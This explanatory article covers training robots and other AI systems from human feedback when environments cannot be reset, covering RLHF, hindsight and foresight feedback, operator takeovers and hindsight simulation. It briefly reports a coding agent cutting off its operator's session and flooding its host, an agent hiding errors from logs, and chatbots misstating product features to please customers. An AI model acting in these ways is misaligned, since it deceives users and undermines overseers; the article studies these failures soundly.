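# Human feedback on physical-world AI actions when the environment cannot be reset

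## How does feedback on a physical action differ from feedback on text?

Human feedback is a method of training AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour. Developers use it when they cannot write a formula in advance that separates good behaviour from bad, as is usually the case with giving a helpful answer or handing someone a knife carefully. A person compares, scores, approves or corrects what the system does, and training makes the approved behaviour more likely. The *policy* is the AI system that proposes or takes the actions and learns from the feedback, and the *evaluator* is the person who judges.

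*Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes feedback in which an evaluator watches a single behaviour and reacts to each decision, and feedback in which an evaluator watches two behaviours and picks the better one. Comparison suits language models because they can produce two answers to a request almost as easily as one. When the environment cannot be reset, a robot that lifts a wet glass by the rim cannot also lift it by the stem from the same position, so the evaluator has no second action to compare with the first.

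### From a comparison to a trained policy

The comparison method used for language models is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). For example, given the prompt "explain to a six-year-old why the sky is blue", the policy writes two completions (continuations of the prompt), and the evaluator reads both and marks the better one. *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (Chang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard form of the two steps that follow once developers have many such judgements. Developers first fit a *reward model*, a separate model that learns from the judgements to score any completion. The policy then writes new completions, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring completions more probable.

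The link between a judgement and a score is usually the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into ratings. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two completions, the probability that the evaluator prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The difference is 1, so the formula gives about a 73% chance that the evaluator prefers A. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded judgements as probable as possible. It does this by lowering the total penalty over all the comparisons, where the penalty for each judgement is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. In this example, the penalty is 0.31 if the evaluator chose A and 1.31 if the evaluator chose B. If evaluators pick A only half the time, training moves the two scores closer until they are equal.

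The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 73%. Anything that raises or lowers both scores equally, including how hard the prompt was, doesn't affect the result, so the evaluator's choice gives information only about the completions.

### Where the reset hides

That cancellation depends on both completions having started from the same place. A *reset* returns the environment to an earlier state so that someone can try another action from the same starting point. With text, a reset takes so little effort that accounts of RLHF rarely mention it. After the policy writes one completion, the developer feeds in the prompt again, and the policy writes another that is unaffected by the first. The developer can repeat this as many times as needed. None of the completions has had any effect on the world when the evaluator reads them.

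Chang and colleagues are unusual in openly stating the assumption that generation can be reset to an earlier state. In text generation, a state is a prompt plus a partial sentence, and feeding that text back into the model restores it. This works because the "environment" only appends the chosen word, a rule that is known and deterministic. Their algorithm restarts generation from the middle of existing texts as well as from the prompt. On a summarisation task, its output beat that of two standard methods, with GPT-4 as the judge. Ordinary RLHF also relies on resets, but only to the prompt.

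Comparing two robot attempts can favor the worse action when they start from different scenes. Suppose a robot makes a good grasp in a cluttered sink and a poor grasp on a clear table. The good grasp is worth 1 point more than the poor one, but clutter lowers the score of either grasp by 2 points because things in a full sink get knocked and chipped. An evaluator who compares the outcomes therefore sees the good grasp as 1 point worse. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the evaluator has a 27% chance of preferring it, compared with 73% if both grasps had started from the same scene. A reward model that also receives an image of the starting scene could learn to correct for clutter, given enough varied examples, but estimating the effect of clutter is much harder than canceling it out by using the same starting scene.

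The same dependence is plainer still in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a training algorithm that scores each answer against a group of answers to the same prompt. *State2State* (2026) gives the calculation. The policy makes G attempts at one task, attempt i earns a reward R with subscript i, and the training signal for that attempt is its *advantage*:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

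If two of four attempts succeed, with a reward of 1 for each success and 0 for each failure, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. Each success then gets an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. With a single attempt, the mean equals that attempt's reward, so the reward minus the mean is zero and the policy learns nothing. The same happens when every attempt in a group succeeds or every attempt fails.

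Older algorithms can learn from one attempt per situation instead of a group of attempts. They train a value function, which estimates how well the policy will do on average from a given state, and compare each result with that estimate. The comparison is therefore partly with a prediction of what would usually have happened.

Robotics researchers who want a group of attempts from the same starting point run the policy inside a *world model*, a learned predictor that simulates how the surroundings will change under a sequence of actions. *World-Gymnast* (2026) generates a set of attempts from one initial camera image, has a vision-language model mark each as a success or a failure, and uses the group average as the baseline. In *Physical Canvas* (2026), eight simulated attempts share one real starting condition, and the training procedure compares each only with others from that start. *Rollback*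 (2026) gives the reason for using a world model: "Unlike a physical environment, a world model can also be rewound." All three recover the structure of RLHF for text, but the outcomes they compare are simulated.

### No second try, and no undo

In the physical world, the environment may be impossible to reset and actions may be irreversible. Either difficulty can occur without the other, but discussions of robots tend to conflate them. For instance, *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a world with "no sandbox and no undo". Without a reset, nobody can try the same starting state twice. An *irreversible action* is one whose effects nobody can reasonably undo.

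A physical situation can be impossible to reset even when the action does no harm. For example, a self-driving car might join a motorway behind a lorry without hurting anyone or damaging anything, and ten seconds later the manoeuvre has left no trace. But the same arrangement of vehicles, speeds and drivers will not recur, so nobody can find out what would have happened if the car had pulled in ahead of the lorry.

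When a robot cuts parts from metal blanks, a wrong cut permanently ruins the blank, but the starting state can be recreated, as in crash testing. The next blank is nearly identical, and once someone has clamped it in place, the robot faces the same starting state as before. Its designers can compare as many cutting paths as they have blanks.

Suppose a household robot puts a hand-knitted jumper through a hot wash and it shrinks permanently. The jumper was the only one of its kind, so nobody can put an identical one through a cool wash for comparison.

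Preventing irreversible damage and comparing alternative actions require different remedies. Wang and colleagues built Thea, a software framework through which a language model operates a robot, and their safety measures all act before the robot moves. Thea takes a fresh reading of the distance to nearby obstacles, blocks the robot's base from driving where there is no room, and lets the model stop and ask the user when it is unsure. These measures are sensible responses to irreversibility, but they do not help an evaluator judge whether a different action would have gone better, and blocking an action leaves one fewer outcome to learn from. A stock of spare blanks makes that comparison possible again but does not prevent damage.

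An environment can be impossible to reset simply because each trial takes too long. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents that write programs for robots, laboratories and industrial machines, describes SlowLab, a test in which an agent manages four simulated greenhouse compartments for a single one-year season and then recommends a climate policy. Three low-cost language-model agents ran their compartments in two synchronous batches, so nothing they measured during the season changed what they planted. They finished near the standard grower's setting and below a conventional statistical optimiser that had started from that setting. The year was their only chance to learn in the usual way, by waiting for an outcome and then trying something else, and they did not use it.

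### The outcome that nobody observes

When the environment cannot be reset, an evaluator cannot observe the outcomes of two alternative actions from the same state. Suppose a policy can take action a or action b. If it takes a, the evaluator can in principle see what a led to, but b is an *untaken action* and has no outcome to inspect. A judgement that a was better than b therefore compares an observed result with a forecast. If the evaluator judges before the policy acts, the judgement compares two forecasts.

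A human evaluator can also make the forecast. An evaluator who says the robot should have gone around the other side of the table is predicting that the other side was clear. Even a score of seven out of ten for a single action presumably depends on some idea of what a ten would have looked like in that kitchen.

Medicine has long had the same problem, since no patient can both take a drug and go without it. Researchers work around this by assigning the drug at random across many patients and comparing average outcomes. A warehouse robot that makes thousands of similar picks a day can learn the same way, and this may be the best method available for routine work. But averages don't show which action was better in a particular situation, and they help little when situations seldom repeat or when the worse of the actions being tested causes damage.

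The framing of this problem as one about feedback comes from Rubi Hudson of the University of Toronto. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) imagines training an AI system that generates candidate actions the way a language model generates candidate completions. Ideally, a reward model would evaluate the outcome of each candidate. When training in a live environment, though, the system can take only one of the actions, so the reward model has to evaluate predicted outcomes. The conference version (Hudson, 2025) lists forecasting outcomes "for multiple actions when only one action can be taken" among the coming uses of AI prediction.

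This kind of feedback relies heavily on the *predictor*, the model that makes the forecasts. Eight candidate actions give 28 pairs to compare. Once the policy has acted, seven of those pairs compare the observed outcome with a forecast, and the other 21 compare two forecasts. Seven of the eight forecasts are never checked against a real outcome. Hudson concludes that this feedback needs accurate predictions for the untaken actions as well as the chosen one, and worries about what happens when the predictions influence the choice (performative prediction). The scenario is a motivating example in a theoretical paper. Hudson's experiments use a small artificial environment, with no robot and no human evaluator, so they do not measure how often the difficulty arises in practice.

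### How sharp is the contrast?

The difference is less sharp than it may seem, because text also becomes irreversible once someone reads it or acts on it. RLHF for language models works smoothly in large part because the evaluator judges the completion itself, which is all on the screen. An evaluator who wanted to judge what the completion caused, such as whether a reader of medical advice recovered, would see the result of only the answer the reader followed. They would have to guess the effect of the other answer, just as they would have to guess what would have happened if a robot had taken a different route around a table.

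Software agents, which run commands and call outside services, fall between text and physical action. A developer can give such an agent a disposable copy of a computer and restore the copy after every attempt. Live systems lack that protection, and sending an email to a customer is about as irreversible as dropping a plate. Li and colleagues point out that version control can restore an earlier state of a program, but not of a database or an external service. They also describe a preliminary run in which a coding agent, working on programs for simulated robots, cut off its operator's remote session and then overloaded the host machine with copies of a process.

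People can approximately reset many robot tasks, but doing so takes work, such as a laboratory assistant putting a block back on its mark. Li and colleagues describe ENPIRE, a system in which coding agents improve the training of physical robots. It includes purpose-built routines that check the result of a trial and return the equipment to its starting position. Even with a perfect reset, one trial of each action would not reliably show which is better, because contact, friction and sensor noise vary from run to run. If action a succeeds 80% of the time and action b 60%, a single trial of each gives the right ranking 32% of the time, the wrong one 12%, and a tie 56%. More trials would make the ranking more reliable, but each one needs another reset.

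Retrying a failed step is a common substitute for resetting the environment, but it can still assume a reset. Wang and colleagues calculate that, with a perfect judge of success, a step that works with probability p succeeds within k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, so one retry raises an 85% success rate to 98%. The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance. They regard this as conservative, since a well-designed system diagnoses the failure and adjusts its next attempt. That seems right when a gripper closes on empty air, but not when the first attempt knocks a glass to the floor and leaves the second with no chance of success.

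The best available estimate of how much resets help comes from simulation. Li and colleagues report results from Embodied First Exam, a benchmark in which coding agents control simulated robots. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 28% of the tests when it was limited to the robot's own sensors and could not reset. With unlimited resets and saved states, it succeeded on 53%. About two thirds of those successes started from a saved state, which let the agent retry a hard stage without repeating the whole task. Letting it ask for the exact position of every object helped less, raising success to 45%. The agent was correcting its own work, with no evaluator involved, so resets could help more or less when a human gives feedback.

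An engineered reset also determines which situations people can judge. Li and colleagues warn that a routine that restores only convenient states keeps trials running but removes the states in which a program most needs testing. A trainer who always tidies the kitchen before the next attempt will collect hundreds of comparisons from tidy kitchens but none from a kitchen where a pan is on fire and a child is in the doorway.

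## How far can people teach robots by judging what has already happened?

Most robots that learn from people today learn from what they have already done. A robot attempts a task, and a person watches the attempt or a recording of it and judges how it went. This judgement is *hindsight feedback*, because the person gives it after seeing the outcome.

There is a good case for teaching robots only by judging what has already happened. Someone teaching a robot to make coffee needs to know whether there is coffee in the cup, not what would have happened if the robot had held the cup differently. After a few hundred attempts, a training algorithm can learn which grips tend to end well. This method requires a lot of repetition, which is clearly practical for some useful jobs. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, describe a robot from the company Physical Intelligence that made espresso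 drinks for 13 hours straight after being trained largely in this way.

### Judging a recording

People can replay a recording even when they cannot recreate the situation. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 methods of judging robot behaviour, describes two ways to use such recordings. One is to show an evaluator two recorded stretches of motion and ask which is better. A reward model learns from these choices, as it does for language models. PEBBLE, a method of this type, needs fewer human choices partly because it rescores its stored recordings whenever the reward model changes.

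Comparing recordings requires no reset, but two recordings seldom begin in the same scene, so the problem of the cluttered sink remains.

The other way, *reward sketching*, needs only one recording. The evaluator draws a curve between 0 and 1 along the timeline to show how close the robot seems to finishing, while the screen displays the matching video frame. If a robot lifts a block towards a stack and drops it, the curve might climb to 0.7 and then fall to 0.2 when the block falls, whereas a single mark for the whole run would record only a failure. The evaluator can also watch the ending before deciding how promising the middle was. A reward model trained on a small set of these curves then scores every moment of a much larger collection of recordings.

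### Taking over the controls

A low score indicates that something went wrong, but not what the policy should have done instead. An evaluator who takes over the controls supplies the missing action in a state that the policy reached. Corrections in such states matter because, as Zhang and colleagues explain, a policy that copies demonstrations makes small errors that lead it into states the demonstrators never visited, where it makes larger errors. The DAgger algorithm addresses this problem by collecting the expert's actions in the states the policy reaches.

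HG-DAgger, a variant of DAgger first tried on self-driving cars, lets the person decide when to intervene. The driver takes over when the car enters an unsafe state, and the driver's actions become new demonstrations. Sirius applies the same idea to robot arms already at work, and weights each takeover according to how reliable the robot has been in that state.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, combined takeovers with reinforcement learning in a system called HIL-SERL. For each task, an operator first steers the arm remotely, usually for about five minutes, to collect examples of success and failure. These examples train a classifier that decides from camera images whether the task is complete, generally with more than 95% accuracy. The operator then demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times. After that,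 the robot practises, earning a reward only when the classifier detects success. The operator watches and takes over with a 3D mouse when the robot gets stuck or heads for a state it cannot recover from.

HIL-SERL keeps demonstrations and practice in separate stores and draws half of its training data from each. The operator's corrections go into both stores, while the policy's own actions go only into the practice store, so corrections carry extra weight. A value function learns from the rewards which actions lead to success, and the policy shifts towards those actions, whether they came from the operator or its own practice, rather than simply copying the corrections.

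The table gives results for six of the tasks, each from 100 test trials. The imitation baseline for the first four is HG-DAgger, which had as many trials as HIL-SERL and a comparable number of takeovers. The baseline for the last two is a policy trained on demonstrations alone.

| Task | Training time (hours) | Success, imitation baseline | Success, HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 | 29% | 100% |
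| Clipping a USB cable in place | 1.25 | 95% | 100% |
| Fitting a car dashboard with two arms | 2 | 41% | 100% |
| Fitting a timing belt with two arms | 6 | 2% | 100% |
| Whipping a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 | 8% | 100% |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 1 | 46% | 100% |

Luo and colleagues measured takeovers as a share of the time steps in each trial, and this share fell to zero by the end of training on the tasks they plotted. Only some tasks required corrections. With 200 demonstrations and no corrections, the robot inserted the memory card 48% of the time and never fitted the dashboard, but it flipped the object every time. Flipping is quick and the robot can try again at once, so it could learn from observed outcomes without corrections. The team ran all of these trials in prepared workspaces and did not test the policies in unstructured surroundings.

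Later work keeps the same division of labour. *ReF-HIL* (2026) starts each of five real tasks with 20 successful demonstrations, then lets the robot practise while a person corrects it with a 3D mouse. The tasks include precision assembly and longer jobs with materials that bend.

### Practice at a larger scale

The espresso robot learned through a method called RECAP, which starts from a much larger policy. Physical Intelligence first trained that policy on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations across many robots and tasks. For each new job, the robot practises, people label every run as a success or a failure, and operators take over during some runs.

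RECAP turns those labels into feedback on individual actions with a value function, V, which estimates how many steps remain until success. Each step costs 1 point, so V is the negative of that number, and a failed run incurs a large extra penalty. The advantage of an action is

$$A = \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} r_{t+k} + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

where r is the reward at each step, o is what the robot observes, and N is 50 steps when the robot practises a specific job. Suppose the robot is folding a shirt and V puts it 400 steps from the end. If it is 300 steps from the end 50 steps later, the advantage is −50 − 300 + 400 = +50, since the robot has gained 50 steps on the estimate. If it drops a sleeve and the estimate rises to 420, the advantage is −70.

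Each action then gets a text label, "positive" if its advantage exceeds a threshold and "negative" if not. The policy trains on actions with both labels. When the robot is in use, the policy receives the "positive" label, which prompts it to choose better actions. V is itself a forecast, but every new run tests it, which isn't possible for a forecast about an action the robot never took.

Amin and colleagues used no takeovers to train robots to fold T-shirts and shorts. Two rounds of 300 runs on four robots raised the success rate above 90% and increased the number of garments folded per hour by 50%. Assembling cardboard boxes took two rounds of 960 runs each, 600 unaided and 360 with takeovers. If every run lasted the full ten minutes that the test allowed for a box, each round would take 160 hours of robot time. Output fell after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second,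 when the robot folded and labelled about 90% of boxes within the time limit.

The best evidence for hindsight feedback comes from a narrower test. The robot often folded a shirt with the collar facing down, but the team wanted it facing up. Marking the results of two rounds of 600 runs, without new demonstrations or takeovers, was enough to get the robot to fold the shirt correctly 97% of the time.

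### Putting the scene back

Both systems need the scene reset hundreds of times. In HIL-SERL, either the robot follows a scripted motion back to the start or the operator rearranges the objects by hand. To make resets easier, Luo and colleagues counted a memory card as inserted before its latch clicked shut, so that it would come out again. Amin and colleagues list resets, labels and takeovers as work that their system still leaves to people.

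Autonomous or reset-free reinforcement learning tries to remove the work of resetting the environment between attempts. One approach is to train the robot on tasks that undo each other. After putting a block in a drawer, for example, it practises taking the block out. Luo and colleagues credit this line of research with making it possible to train robots with minimal human intervention, although they did not rely on it themselves. Training on paired tasks assumes that the robot can return from every state it reaches. If the block rolls under the table, training stops until someone fetches it, and no practice tasks can restore a broken plate.

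A rough reset may be good enough when the aim is to learn which of two policies is better on average. *RoboArena* (2025) ranks seven general-purpose robot policies in this way. Evaluators choose their own tasks and surroundings, run two policies without knowing which is which, and say which they prefer. According to *RoboColosseum* (2026), which borrows the idea, evaluators at seven academic institutions made 612 such comparisons, running the two policies back to back in matched scenes. The resulting ranking was closer to one from exhaustive testing than was the ranking from the conventional method, in which a single site runs fixed tests.

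The Bradley-Terry model suggests why comparisons can rank policies correctly even when the scenes don't match exactly. Suppose one policy is better by 1 point, which gives it a 73% chance of winning in identical scenes. Now suppose small differences in the scene add 2 points to one policy or the other, with equal probability. The better policy wins 95% of the comparisons in which the scene helps it and 27% of the rest, or 61% overall. Enough comparisons would still rank it first, but reaching the same confidence takes about five times as many as with identical scenes. If the scene consistently favoured the policy that ran second, say because the first run had nudged the objects closer, more comparisons would help only if the order of the policies varied.

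This kind of ranking describes policies on average, not single actions. If the 612 comparisons among seven policies were spread evenly, each pair would have about 29, across different tasks and rooms. *RoboArena* also covers only one type of robot arm, and its freely chosen scenes make it hard to test the effect of a single change.

### What a takeover hides

A person who takes over from a robot is acting on what they expect to happen, even though the takeover looks like feedback on something that has already happened. For example, an operator might grab the controls as a gripper swings towards a glass because they expect a collision. The glass survives whether the gripper would have hit it or stopped short, and the record looks the same in both cases. Nobody can tell from it whether the takeover was necessary, because the takeover prevented them from seeing what the gripper would have done.

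RECAP depends more on the operator's corrections being good than HIL-SERL does. It labels every corrective action positive, which Amin and colleagues consider reasonable if experts always provide good corrections, though they concede that even experts cannot guarantee consistent quality. HIL-SERL is less vulnerable to poor corrections because its value function can learn that other actions succeed faster. It still cannot determine how the run would have ended if the operator had not intervened.

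Takeovers can also make a policy look better than it is. Luo and colleagues advise operators against long takeovers that carry the task through to success, because these lead the value function to overestimate. This probably happens because the states just before the takeover get credit for the operator's success. Successes produced by operators also inflate the success rates recorded during training. In their HG-DAgger runs, operators intervened often and the task usually succeeded, so the policy's own success rate was probably lower than recorded.

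Where failures do little harm, developers could check for needless takeovers by having the operator hold back in a random tenth of the cases where they would have taken over, and recording what happens. This would measure how often operators are right that the robot is about to fail, but it is least acceptable where failures do the most harm, which is also where those forecasts matter most.

Constant supervision takes a lot of human time, so some methods automate the decision to intervene and make the forecast of trouble explicit. ThriftyDAgger requests help, up to a set limit, when a state looks unfamiliar or likely to end in failure. Sirius-Fleet uses world models to predict failures across a group of working robots. Even HG-DAgger uses the states where drivers took over to set a threshold for warnings after training, so a nervous driver would produce a system that warns too readily.

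Some actions end before anyone can intervene. The whip in the Jenga task moves so fast that Luo and colleagues replaced live corrections with 30 recorded demonstrations. The robot then learned by whipping at towers, which is acceptable because a fallen tower only takes time to rebuild.

### Failures that teach too little

Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, point out that a failed attempt may damage an object or leave the robot in a state from which it cannot continue its plan. The successes described above come from jobs where this rarely matters. In box assembly, for example, most failures happened because the robot ran out of time. A robot learning to lift patients out of bed cannot practise through failed attempts in the same way, because a patient could fall, and a takeover helps only if the operator foresees the fall.

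Rare accidents are a separate difficulty, because practice may never produce one. HIL-SERL's perfect scores come from 100 trials per task, and a policy that failed 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 100. If a serious accident happened once in 10,000 runs, the 1,920 runs in RECAP's two rounds of box assembly would have a 17% chance of including one. Without an example, the evaluator and the value function have no basis for giving lower scores to the actions that lead to such an accident.

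Other outcomes happen, but the evaluator does not see them. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robot washing a cup. Every movement can succeed and the cup can still be dirty, so someone has to check separately that it is clean. In HIL-SERL's computer assembly, the classifier for each step checks whether the part is in place. The team could tell whether the computer worked only by switching it on after the last step. It booted, but until then the robot would have received full reward for installing a part with hidden damage.

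### The price of an early verdict

Wan and colleagues describe these difficulties as a trade-off between a verdict's *availability* and its *credibility*. A verdict is more available when it takes fewer resources to produce, arrives earlier in a run, and can be given more often. Its credibility is how strongly a high score indicates that the robot did the task well. They sort the methods in their survey by whether the judgement comes from a person, a written rule, a trained model, or a signal inside the policy, such as its uncertainty. They find that credibility falls as availability rises across these groups.

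This pattern is qualitative and has exceptions. A written safety rule can be easy to apply and even come with a formal proof, provided its assumptions about the robot and its surroundings are true. HIL-SERL's classifier is also easy to use and accurate, but it covers only one task in one prepared workspace.

Human judgements involve this trade-off too. People can judge a run more reliably after watching it to the end, but by then any damage is done. Taking over from the robot earlier can prevent the damage, but the decision relies on a prediction of how the run would end. People can also score generated rollouts without risk to the robot, but those scores are reliable only if the simulated ending matches what would really have happened.

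Developers often train a model on human verdicts and let it judge the remaining cases, so that people have fewer to judge. Wan and colleagues note that the result depends on how closely the new cases resemble those that people judged. Current automatic judges still make many mistakes. Li and colleagues report that on FailBench, a test of whether models can tell success from failure in robot manipulation, the best of thirteen vision-language judges scored 77%, where guessing would score 50%.

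Errors of this size matter. The calculation in which one retry raised success from 85% to 98% assumed a perfect judge, but Wang and colleagues also give a version for a judge that is right with probability α. With one retry allowed, the chance that the robot succeeds and the judge accepts the result is

$$p\,\alpha\,(1 + r), \qquad r = p(1-\alpha) + (1-p)\alpha$$

where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds and r is the chance that the judge calls for a retry, rightly or wrongly. A judge that is right 77% of the time raises the 85% to only 86%, because it accepts some failures and sends the robot back to redo work that was already finished.

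## Is it better to judge an action before or after its outcome is known?

Someone who stops a robot from putting a cold glass dish on a hot hob has to judge the action before it happens. This is *foresight feedback*, which relies on the evaluator's own expectation of the outcome. *Simulated hindsight* is a compromise between foresight and hindsight feedback. A model generates an outcome, and the evaluator judges the action after seeing that outcome but before the robot moves.

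Researchers disagree about whether it is better to judge an action after its outcome is known, even when that is possible. One group found that feedback given before the outcome was known taught chatbots to mislead their users, and that feedback based on simulated outcomes largely prevented this. Another argues that rewarding outcomes teaches capable AI systems to arrange outcomes that merely look good, so feedback should be based on an action's expected consequences. Both groups ran their experiments on software, so applying their results to robots requires some care.

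### What the evaluator has to guess

An evaluator who approves an action in advance needs to know the situation, what the action will cause, and how the policy will behave afterwards.

An evaluator may not be able to see even the present situation in full. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an AI agent installs software and the evaluator reads only the log. The agent can add an instruction that keeps error messages out of the log, so the evaluator can't tell from an empty log whether something failed. The paper models the evaluator with a belief function, B(s | o), which is the probability the evaluator assigns to each sequence of events s that could have produced the observations o.

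Suppose the evaluator gives −1 for a failure and 0 for an uneventful run. A visible error scores −1, but if the evaluator thinks an empty log has a 20% chance of concealing an error, a hidden error scores −0.2. Training will therefore favour hiding errors unless the evaluator is certain that every empty log conceals a failure. A robot whose arm blocks the camera when a cup cracks would benefit in the same way, even if nobody designed it to hide anything.

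The future is harder to judge, because it depends on how well the policy can carry out what the evaluator approves. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an evaluator compares two clips of a car. In one, the car takes a short road along the edge of a cliff, and in the other it takes a longer road well away from the cliff. It doesn't crash in either clip. The short road is better for a car that can repeat the drive perfectly and keep driving well after the clip ends, but not for one that sometimes swerves.

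Suppose driving the short road safely is worth 10 points, the long road 6, and a fall −100. With a 1% chance of falling, the short road is worth 8.9 points on average, and the evaluator should prefer it. With a 10% chance, it is worth −1. The preference should flip at a risk of about 3.6%, but an evaluator cannot tell from a clip of a car that stayed on the road whether the risk was above or below that level.

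Dandekar and colleagues build this belief into the Bradley-Terry model. The probability that the evaluator prefers clip 1 to clip 2 becomes

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (G_1 - G_2)}}, \qquad G = \sum_t \gamma^t A^{\text{belief}}(s_t, a_t)$$

Here A is each action's advantage over what the evaluator imagines the policy would usually do. The imagined policy may be much more or less skilful than the real one. The discount factor γ gives later steps less weight, and α sets how consistently the evaluator picks the higher score. Ideally, the evaluator should imagine the best policy that training on these comparisons could produce, but this is awkward to ask because it requires them to predict the result of their own feedback.

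The team tested how much an evaluator's wrong belief about random moves would lower a policy's score in a small simulated grid, with a goal worth 200 points and two cliff squares worth −200. The policy made random moves at a fixed rate, and the comparisons came from a simulated evaluator who assumed a rate that could be different. When the policy made no random moves, it earned an average of 7.92 points if the evaluator assumed none and 3.47 if the evaluator assumed a rate of 50%. When the policy did move randomly half the time, it lost an average of 7.36 points if the evaluator assumed the correct rate and 8.45 if the evaluator assumed no random moves. Overconfidence therefore did less damage than excessive caution, although that could easily reverse with a larger penalty for falling. The correct belief wasn't always best, since a policy with a random-move rate of 10% did better when the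 evaluator assumed no random moves.

People seem to bring such beliefs to their judgements. Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 people online to compare clips of a simulated self-driving car. Some first watched the car overtake safely, others watched it drift across lanes and crash, and the rest saw no video. Each of the 15 pairs of clips showed one faster and one more cautious car, both driving legally. After attention checks, the team analysed 46 people per group, using only answers given with extreme confidence. Those who had seen the crash favoured cautious driving more than those who had seen the safe overtaking (p = 0.015), but the effect was small, and neither group differed reliably from the people who saw no video.

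With little effort, developers can tell evaluators about a robot's known limits, such as a wide turning circle, and show them recent footage of the policy between batches of comparisons. This should give evaluators more accurate beliefs about the robot's skill, but it helps less with an evaluator whose beliefs come from the policy itself.

### When the policy shapes the forecast

A language model can raise its evaluator's expectations simply by describing things favourably. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that this makes it dangerous to collect feedback before the outcome is known, because training then rewards whatever raises expectations, whether or not they come true. They propose reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS) instead. The work later appeared in the Findings of ACL (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2026).

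They consider a person who talks to an AI system and then acts on what they heard. The person's *utility* is the sum of the rewards they get from acting, with later rewards discounted. An evaluator without hindsight has to estimate that utility from the person's beliefs at the end of the conversation, which gives the *foresight value*. The *hindsight value* takes the state of the world from a world model instead:

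$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[EU(s, z)\big], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P(\cdot \mid w)}\big[EU(s, z)\big]$$

In both formulas, z is the person's state of mind after the conversation, and EU(s, z) is the utility they can expect if the world is in state s and they act on z. The foresight value takes s from the person's belief b, which depends on z and therefore on what the AI system told them. The hindsight value instead takes s from the world model's probability distribution P, which depends on the world model's own information w.

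The argument requires w to be independent of the policy's output. When the world model is a language model, developers can ensure this by leaving the conversation out of its prompt. Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and a suitable purchase is worth 1 point and an unsuitable one −1. A chatbot with no information about the resolution tells the shopper that the set is 8K. If this makes the shopper 95% sure, the foresight value of buying is 0.9, which the chatbot receives as feedback. A world model without the conversation in its prompt might assign a 50% chance that the set is 8K, so the chatbot would receive a hindsight value of 0 whatever it claimed.

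Liang and colleagues conclude that the world model can be inaccurate without giving the policy an incentive to lie. Independence does remove the incentive to deceive the evaluator, but the policy still learns from the world model's mistakes. The conversation affects what the shopper buys, as it should, so a world model that wrongly classes a TV as 8K will reward the chatbot for steering people towards it.

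#### The marketplace experiment

The main test was a simulated shop with ten product categories. In each conversation, the chatbot could see the prices and eight features of three products, some of them unspecified, while the customer had to ask about the features. Llama-3.1-70B, a large language model, played the customer. It chose one of the products or none, and the training loop then depended on the method:

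- Under ordinary RLHF, the simulated customer compared two conversations immediately after choosing.
- Under RLHS, the same large model also acted as the world model and generated the result of each choice, such as whether the product met the customer's requirement. The simulated customer compared the conversations after seeing the results.

Each method used 10,000 such comparisons to train a smaller chatbot, either directly or through a reward model. The team scored the finished chatbots 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the product failed the requirement. If the product met the requirement, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid.

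With a reward model and Llama-2-7B as the chatbot, ordinary RLHF produced an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1 but an average utility of −0.71, so customers were very satisfied with purchases that mostly did not meet their needs. The chatbot told one customer that two sets had 8K resolution when none did. RLHS lowered the satisfaction rating to 0.41 and raised utility to 0.18. Utility was still 0.12 when the chatbot's own, much smaller model replaced the large world model, which supports the claim that a mediocre simulation can remove most of the incentive to mislead.

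The team then tested the chatbots trained by each method with 200 people recruited online, across ten shopping scenarios. The participants asked questions, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

| Measure | RLHF chatbot | RLHS chatbot |
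|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People rated the two chatbots almost identically before they knew the outcome (first row of the table), although one served them far worse. Among people who used the RLHF chatbot, this foresight rating had no detectable correlation with how well the purchase turned out.

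These were shopping chatbots, not physical systems. They were trained on feedback from simulated evaluators rather than humans, and the participants judged them only after training. The outcomes were also very easy to predict, since this meant checking whether a chosen product had a particular feature. A robot's world model has to make harder predictions, such as how the contents of a full pan will slosh.

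The length of the simulation matters too. Liang and colleagues show that if the evaluator sees the first N steps of what happens next, the resulting error in comparing two outcomes is at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}\,(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1 - \gamma}$$

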